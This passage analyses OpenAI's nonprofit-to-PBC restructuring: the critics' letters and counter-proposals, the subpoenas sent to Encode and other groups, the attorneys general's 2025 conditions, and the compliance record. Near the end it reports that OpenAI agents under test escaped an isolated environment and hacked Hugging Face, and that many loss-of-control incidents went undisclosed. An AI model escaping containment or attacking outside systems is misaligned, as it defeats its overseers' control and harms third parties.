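This position was more flexible than the April letter's because it allowed OpenAI to become a PBC and simplify its capital structure, as long as the mission kept its legal priority. The proposals left out the profit caps and the ownership of AGI, but came with a warning that giving these up would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. Separating these issues from the main demand made that demand harder to refuse, because OpenAI's arguments about capital were mostly against the caps.

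### OpenAI's letter to California of 15 May

OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in a 13-page letter to Bonta on 15 May. The letter was a response to a coalition of California nonprofits, but much of it is also relevant to the follow-up. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025) published extracts and disputed many of them.

The lawyers confirmed that the nonprofit would be able to fire the PBC's directors, which had been an open question. Whitmer welcomed this but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit already had.

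They wrote that the PBC would be subject to the nonprofit's control, "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise" is today, but acknowledged that its directors would have to balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests. That balancing is the basis of the letter's main objection. In a later article for Tech Policy Press, the authors said that the nonprofit's right to approve certain decisions was also necessary but "far from sufficient".

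The lawyers also wrote that the nonprofit would "enjoy access to" the PBC's technology and staff. Obsolete's reporter inferred that the nonprofit would have only a licence to the technology and would no longer own or control it. The inference is plausible but relies heavily on one sentence.

Much of the letter was about the critics' motives. The lawyers named Musk nearly twenty times and wrote that the arguments against the restructuring "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". They also faulted the California coalition for saying in April that OpenAI wanted to end the nonprofit's control over its core work, although this was a fair description of the plan at the time. Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing the coalition's members, offering them a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals".

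The lawyers also denied that employees had backed Altman in 2023 to protect their own money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter supporting him told Obsolete that this denial was false, because a sale of employees' shares was under way and people had millions of dollars at stake. The former employee also said the current board was full of Altman's loyalists. This is one anonymous account, but it points to a weakness in both sides' plans, since the power to fire directors achieves little if the nonprofit's board would never use it.

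### The open letter of 4 August

By the summer the Not For Private Gain group had joined the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and the California coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, in organising an open letter to OpenAI itself. Encode announced it on 4 August with more than 100 signatories, including Hinton, Hart, Lessig and the former OpenAI director Helen Toner. More than 10,000 people eventually signed.

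The organisers complained that OpenAI was "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom", in a passage quoted by Al-Sibai, in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*. They asked seven questions:

1. Will OpenAI keep its legal duty to put the charitable mission first?
2. Will the nonprofit keep its power over the business?
3. Do any of the nonprofit's directors stand to gain financially?
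4. Will profits above the caps still go to the nonprofit?
5. Will OpenAI commercialise AGI?
6. Will it keep the commitments in its Charter?
7. Will it disclose the operating agreement for its for-profit subsidiary?

The question about AGI was topical because OpenAI was reportedly renegotiating Microsoft's rights to the technology. Most of the other questions repeated the six safeguards from April. The organisers asked for information instead of a particular remedy, which allowed them to bring in groups that disagreed about what OpenAI should do.

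In his September statement, Taylor addressed only a little of this. He said the PBC's charter would establish that the mission must always guide "safety decisions", which was closer to the authors' first proposal than anything OpenAI had offered before. But he said nothing about other decisions, the profit caps, the ownership of AGI or the operating agreement.

### Critics who wanted other remedies

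The EyesOnOpenAI coalition had more than 60 members by August 2025, including charities, unions and foundations, many of them working on poverty and local services. In January, before the April letter, it had first asked Bonta to investigate. Its members mainly worried that OpenAI's charitable assets, which they thought belonged to the public, would pass to investors for too little. They wanted a transparent valuation and a nonprofit whose directors were independent of the company.

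A fair price and an independent board would have met much of the coalition's concern, while Not For Private Gain argued that no price could make up for losing control of AGI. This was partly a difference of emphasis, since the coalition also objected to the loss of control and the letter also called for independent directors. OpenAI's figure of more than $100 billion mainly addressed the coalition's concern. But Taylor did not explain how OpenAI had valued the nonprofit's control or its claim on profits above the caps, so the figure alone could not show that the price was fair.

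The coalition stayed active after the restructuring. In July 2026, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, the coalition wrote in Fortune (2026) that it had asked the US securities regulator to make the company disclose its governance risks.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had called for the nonprofit to be dissolved. In a letter on the revised plan, it argued that the for-profit's aims determined what the nonprofit did, "not the other way around". Making the nonprofit the largest shareholder as well as the controller would therefore, in the group's view, leave the company accountable to almost nobody else. If the attorneys general allowed the plan anyway, Public Citizen wanted the payment to go to new, independent charities.

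"Not For Private Gain" shared this low opinion of the board's record but proposed repairing the board, while Public Citizen wanted to move the money out of the board's control. The board's failure to make Altman's dismissal last in 2023 is good evidence for Public Citizen's view. But Public Citizen's fallback remedy has a serious drawback, because the new charities would have money but no say over OpenAI, and the board that Public Citizen distrusted would still be in charge of the company.

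Musk shared the letter's view that OpenAI was betraying its charitable purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) summarised his lawsuit as claiming that OpenAI did so by taking billions of dollars from Microsoft and planning to operate for profit. But in February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets.

The position in Not For Private Gain rules out Musk's offer as firmly as it rules out OpenAI's original plan. If the nonprofit may not give up control at any price, it may not sell to Musk either, and a sale would have given control of OpenAI to the owner of a direct competitor. The bid was more useful to critics who wanted compensation, because it gave them a figure to compare with OpenAI's own valuation.

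OpenAI filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025, alleging harassment. It later said he had tried to enlist Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the bid (TRT World, *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs*, 2025), but Zuckerberg did not join. Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026), and in May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI.

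### The subpoenas to Encode and other critics

OpenAI suspected that Musk or another competitor was paying some of its critics. In August 2025 it used the Musk lawsuit to send subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to Encode and to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena as he and his wife sat down to dinner. At least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

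Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoena that October, after Calvin had described the episode in public. He wrote that Encode had been quick to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding. He thought it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called the subpoena routine and said the deputy had been working for a delivery firm that had phoned Calvin beforehand.

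Kwon also published the nine requests, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #15* (2025). Six concern Musk, Meta or bids for OpenAI, and fit Kwon's explanation fairly well. The other three are much broader and cover the name of every Encode funder, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported and legislators were still debating. Kwon replied that "all" is standard wording, and that lawyers on each side then negotiate the scope down.

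Several people disputed that this was routine. A former litigator posting as Michael Page, who had worked at OpenAI and on the Not For Private Gain letter, pointed out that Encode was not a party to the lawsuit and that its court brief already included information about its funding. Delaware's attorney general had filed a brief in the same case. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Whitmer's organisation and the Midas Project, which had filed no brief but had criticised the restructuring.

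Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann told Field (2025) in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that it was "really hard" to see how the critics' funding was relevant to the case. He also expected the searches and legal fees to be very expensive for small groups.

OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, who was suing it and had just tried to buy it. But the lawsuit and the bid do not explain the request about SB 53, and OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk funded Encode. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's executives meant to intimidate critics, as Calvin believes, or left aggressive lawyers unsupervised.

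Encode denied that Musk funded it and refused to hand over any documents. Its lawyers worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Encode had three full-time employees at the time, and Gandhi said it was "terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you" (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Gandhi has rarely commented publicly on the dispute with OpenAI, and this comment was about the subpoenas rather than the restructuring. The Not For Private Gain group had already said in May that it took no money from Musk or any other competitor.

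Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but thought OpenAI could fight him using public information. He warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

In August, a judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering that decision after seeing the scope of OpenAI's demands. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that by 29 August a federal magistrate judge had temporarily blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's role.

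Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objections. Kwon wrote in October that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered, but that the period for gathering evidence had closed, "and that's that". There is no public report of a court ordering Encode to comply or of OpenAI withdrawing the subpoenas, so they probably lapsed. OpenAI continued to press its complaint against Musk, and in April 2026 Kwon asked both attorneys general to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

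## What the attorneys general secured and how far the letter influenced it

OpenAI negotiated the restructuring with California and Delaware while fighting its critics over subpoenas. On 27 October 2025 it signed an agreement with Bonta's office. The next day Jennings announced that she would not object either, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. It got its public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with ordinary uncapped shares. In return it accepted about twenty conditions, most on safety and the powers of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

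### The October 2025 agreements

California's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware's are nearly the same, going by the summary in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The main ones are:

- On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
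- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board. Within a year, a second director had to serve on the nonprofit's board alone.
- The PBC must publish OpenAI's Charter, and must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
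- Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in its own rights.

The mission-only rule is the biggest concession because, for these decisions, it replaces the balancing that PBC law otherwise requires. The rule is in the public benefit provisions of the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and the company can't amend those provisions without the nonprofit's written approval.

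It is less clear which decisions the rule covers. The rule applies to everything the Safety and Security Committee does, but the committee's powers come from a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, neither of which OpenAI has published.

The notice requirement gives the attorneys general time to examine a change and go to court, but they cannot veto it. The nonprofit's powers over the PBC also depend on a special class of shares, Class N, which the nonprofit's board is free to give up. California's agreement has no fixed penalties for a breach. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

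### The result against the six safeguards

In its November 2025 statement, Not for Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Measured against the six safeguards in the April letter, the result was mixed:

| Safeguard | Result | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Only for safety and security decisions | OpenAI has not published how it defines these decisions |
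| 2. Leaders have an enforceable duty to advance the purpose | Partly | The nonprofit's directors keep the duty, but the PBC's directors may balance the mission against profit on other matters |
| 3. Investors' profits have a cap | No | The nonprofit received shares and a warrant instead |
| 4. The board has an independent majority | Yes | The PBC's board decides which of its members are independent |
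| 5. AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No | The nonprofit can still halt a release on safety grounds |
| 6. OpenAI keeps the stop-and-assist commitment | Yes, but weakly | The commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |

The attorneys general lost some legal reach but gained practical means of enforcement. They could previously question anything the nonprofit did in managing the business, but OpenAI had no duty to keep them informed. The nonprofit now manages much less, but OpenAI must meet with them regularly and keep specific promises. Not for Private Gain suggested this might mean more oversight in practice.

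The group overstated the Charter requirement when it wrote that the attorneys general had required the PBC to "adopt" the document. California's memorandum only requires the PBC to "publish" it as a description of the principles it will use. Delaware's summary is somewhat stronger, since it has the PBC "using the principles" to carry out the mission, and a lawyer in Jennings's office told the *Financial Times* that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". The Charter's stop-and-assist promise therefore remains a public commitment, but it would be hard to enforce in court. The group acknowledged that only the certificate of incorporation could make it legally binding.

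The loss of AGI is clearer. Microsoft's rights now cover it, so OpenAI can no longer keep it off the market for humanity's sake. Not for Private Gain called this "a poignant loss", but conceded that nonprofit ownership of AGI might be hard to reconcile with selling shares to the public.

### What the nonprofit received for the profit caps

The nonprofit received 26 per cent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received 27 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

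Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The nonprofit's old direct share, reportedly 2 per cent, would have been worth $10 billion at the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. If OpenAI stays near that valuation, the nonprofit is much richer than it would have been under the caps.

The nonprofit may end up with far less than it would have under the profit caps if OpenAI builds AGI and earns enormous profits. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the nonprofit. A 26 per cent stake would be worth about $8 trillion, before counting the warrant or any dilution by new shares. These figures are very speculative.

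Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history. He thought control alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20 to 40 per cent of the company, before counting profits above the caps. But the nonprofit kept part of its control, so it should not expect full payment for that control.

The attorneys general, or the bargaining they made possible, probably improved the terms. In January 2025 the press reported a nonprofit stake of about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 per cent of the company depending on the valuation used. The stake grew to $130 billion partly because OpenAI's value rose, but the nonprofit's percentage rose too.

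Not for Private Gain also raised concerns about the warrant's effect on safety, because the nonprofit gains if OpenAI grows tenfold within a fixed time, and a committee of that same nonprofit decides whether to hold models back.

### Overlapping boards and Public Citizen's verdict

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the PBC also sat on the nonprofit's board. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The nonprofit's power to dismiss the PBC's directors was therefore held mostly by those same directors. Page Hedley told Obsolete that this overlap significantly undermined the power. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, was more hopeful, because the nonprofit's directors still owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce.

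The promise of an independent majority has a similar problem. By Obsolete's count, four of the PBC's eight directors plausibly fail the independence test. Altman is an employee, and Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi have businesses that are OpenAI customers or could profit from its success. That would leave four independent directors, one short of a majority. But California let the board decide which directors count as independent.

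Shareholders can also remove PBC directors with a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit's 26 per cent stake provides some protection, because if the nonprofit votes against a removal, holders of about 90 per cent of the remaining shares have to agree to it. That protection shrinks as OpenAI issues new shares.

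Public Citizen judged the deal more harshly than Not for Private Gain did. In a statement under Robert Weissman's name on the day of the announcement, Public Citizen called the restructuring "impermissible" because it subordinated the nonprofit to the for-profit. It had already written in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. If that is right, giving the same board new powers achieves very little.

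EyesOnOpenAI was also unhappy. CalMatters reported that it had wanted OpenAI's charitable assets to go to an independent nonprofit, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest". These critics have a good argument because the boards overlap, but the overlap does not show that the committee is powerless. Testimony in 2026 suggested that the committee's power had some effect.

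### How much the letter influenced the outcome

OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control 18 days after the signatories sent their letter. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but much had happened before it arrived:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2024 | Jennings begins her review after news of OpenAI's plans |
| Late 2024 | Bonta's office asks OpenAI for information |
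| January 2025 | The coalition later called EyesOnOpenAI asks Bonta to investigate |
| February 2025 | The *Financial Times* reports that OpenAI may give the nonprofit special powers over the new company's board, to fend off Musk |
| 9 April 2025 | The California coalition sends Bonta a petition |
| 17 April 2025 | The Not for Private Gain signatories send their letter |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will stay in control |

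The February report is the strongest evidence against giving the letter most of the credit. It shows that, two months before the letter, OpenAI was considering a form of nonprofit control as a defence against a hostile takeover. Not for Private Gain itself cited the report in a footnote to its November assessment.

No official is known to have credited the letter. Delaware's announcement attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta credited a long investigation and "extensive negotiations" by his office. Public officials have an interest in taking credit, but apart from Microsoft and possibly a judge, the two attorneys general were the only people outside OpenAI who could have stopped the deal.

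OpenAI credited the attorneys general and unnamed "civic leaders". That phrase fits the California coalition of charities and unions better than a group of professors and former employees. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) addresses the coalition's petition and not the April letter.

*EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a press release from coalition member the Economic Security Project, calls the coalition "one of the driving forces" behind California's investigation. That claim has the same weakness as any claim for the letter, since Delaware had started its review before the coalition first wrote to Bonta. Not for Private Gain was more modest and thanked the coalition, former employees and the staff of the attorneys general as well as its own signatories.

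The group more plausibly influenced the conditions than caused the reversal. Its follow-up of 12 May proposed writing the mission's priority into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and the attorneys general secured this for safety and security matters. They also adopted the group's proposal to protect the nonprofit's powers from later amendment. They did not secure the coalition's main demand, a separate charity with the assets.

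The attorneys general had their own reasons to insist on safety. In September 2025, after reports linking ChatGPT to suicides, they warned OpenAI's board that they would enforce its duty to deploy AI safely. Jennings had also hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and her office said that putting the mission first had been one of her aims from the start. The attorneys general might have secured similar conditions without the letter.

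The letter most likely added respected names and a detailed legal argument to an effort already under way. This may have made it easier for the attorneys general to ask for more. There is no public evidence that Gandhi took part in the later negotiations.

The attorneys general also faced pressure from OpenAI. Obsolete noted that OpenAI executives had told the *Wall Street Journal* the company might leave California if it did not get its way. The first condition in California's agreement is that both headquarters stay in the state. This pressure may help explain why Bonta settled for conditions instead of trying to block the restructuring.

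### Compliance in the first year

Not for Private Gain named five indicators in November 2025 that would show whether OpenAI took the new structure seriously. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI had clearly met one of them:

| Indicator | Record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors take their duties to both boards seriously | Little public evidence either way |
| The nonprofit appoints an independent director with relevant expertise | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September |
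| The nonprofit appoints an independent and qualified chief executive | Still vacant in the group's September review |
| The Safety and Security Committee gets staff and money | No public sign of dedicated staff in that review |
| OpenAI becomes more transparent | First annual report and key documents still unpublished in that review |

Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had advised the US government. His appointment also met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, about seven weeks before the deadline. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a website published around the deal's first anniversary. Two of the nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026 and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

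The report card graded OpenAI as having met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The EyesOnOpenAI coalition almost certainly published it. The report card's site quotes the publisher's own May 2026 letter to Bonta, and the wording closely matches the Economic Security Project's summary of a letter the coalition sent him that month.

The criticism of the boards is fair, but some of the others go too far. The writers accuse OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, although the agreement preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not for Private Gain found no public change to it since the restructuring. They also treat proper staffing of the Safety and Security Committee as an explicit requirement, but the agreement requires the PBC to provide whatever resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's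 board decides, so its directors share responsibility if the committee has no staff.

In its September 2026 review of 20 commitments, Not for Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, where there was no sign of a breach but often little public information. It considered three potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the provision of resources and the independent majority. It rated one partly met and left the other three open.

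The best evidence that the new system works is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested two delays to models. Requests for more information had caused other delays, and Kolter reported no pushback. This is more than Public Citizen's verdict suggests. But the public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee.

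Testimony from Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", although under the agreements the nonprofit is also supposed to check the PBC's safety decisions.

OpenAI's move towards a public share offering will further test the nonprofit's control. In September 2026 Not for Private Gain cited reports that the offering would come in 2027 or sooner, and asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive it. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board through its Class N shares. This arrangement protects the nonprofit's control from dilution, but new investors may press for its removal.

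EyesOnOpenAI has asked Bonta to reopen the deal before the offering and obtain an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets. It also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The contract is worth $20 billion, and Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, according to the report card.

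### Musk's defeat and California's lawsuit

Musk had rejected the settlement with the attorneys general. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, told Bloomberg Law that they "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". The jury's verdict for OpenAI in May 2026 left the restructuring in place. Musk's lawsuit still helped other critics by producing the testimony from Kolter and Taylor and much of the evidence about executives' outside investments.

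In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, alleging that they had misled and endangered the public.

The lawsuit does not appear to rest on the October 2025 agreement. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable parent, and the introduction does not mention the agreement. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

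This is a little surprising, because the accusations closely match what the agreement was meant to prevent. Bonta's lawyers allege that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which its directors are not allowed to do on safety and security issues. The lawyers may have chosen the other laws because those carry penalties and do not require proof of what OpenAI's directors were thinking.

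The lawyers also accuse OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, and write that it answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the accusation is true, the regular meetings OpenAI promised in 2025 did not give California the information it needed.

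OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).
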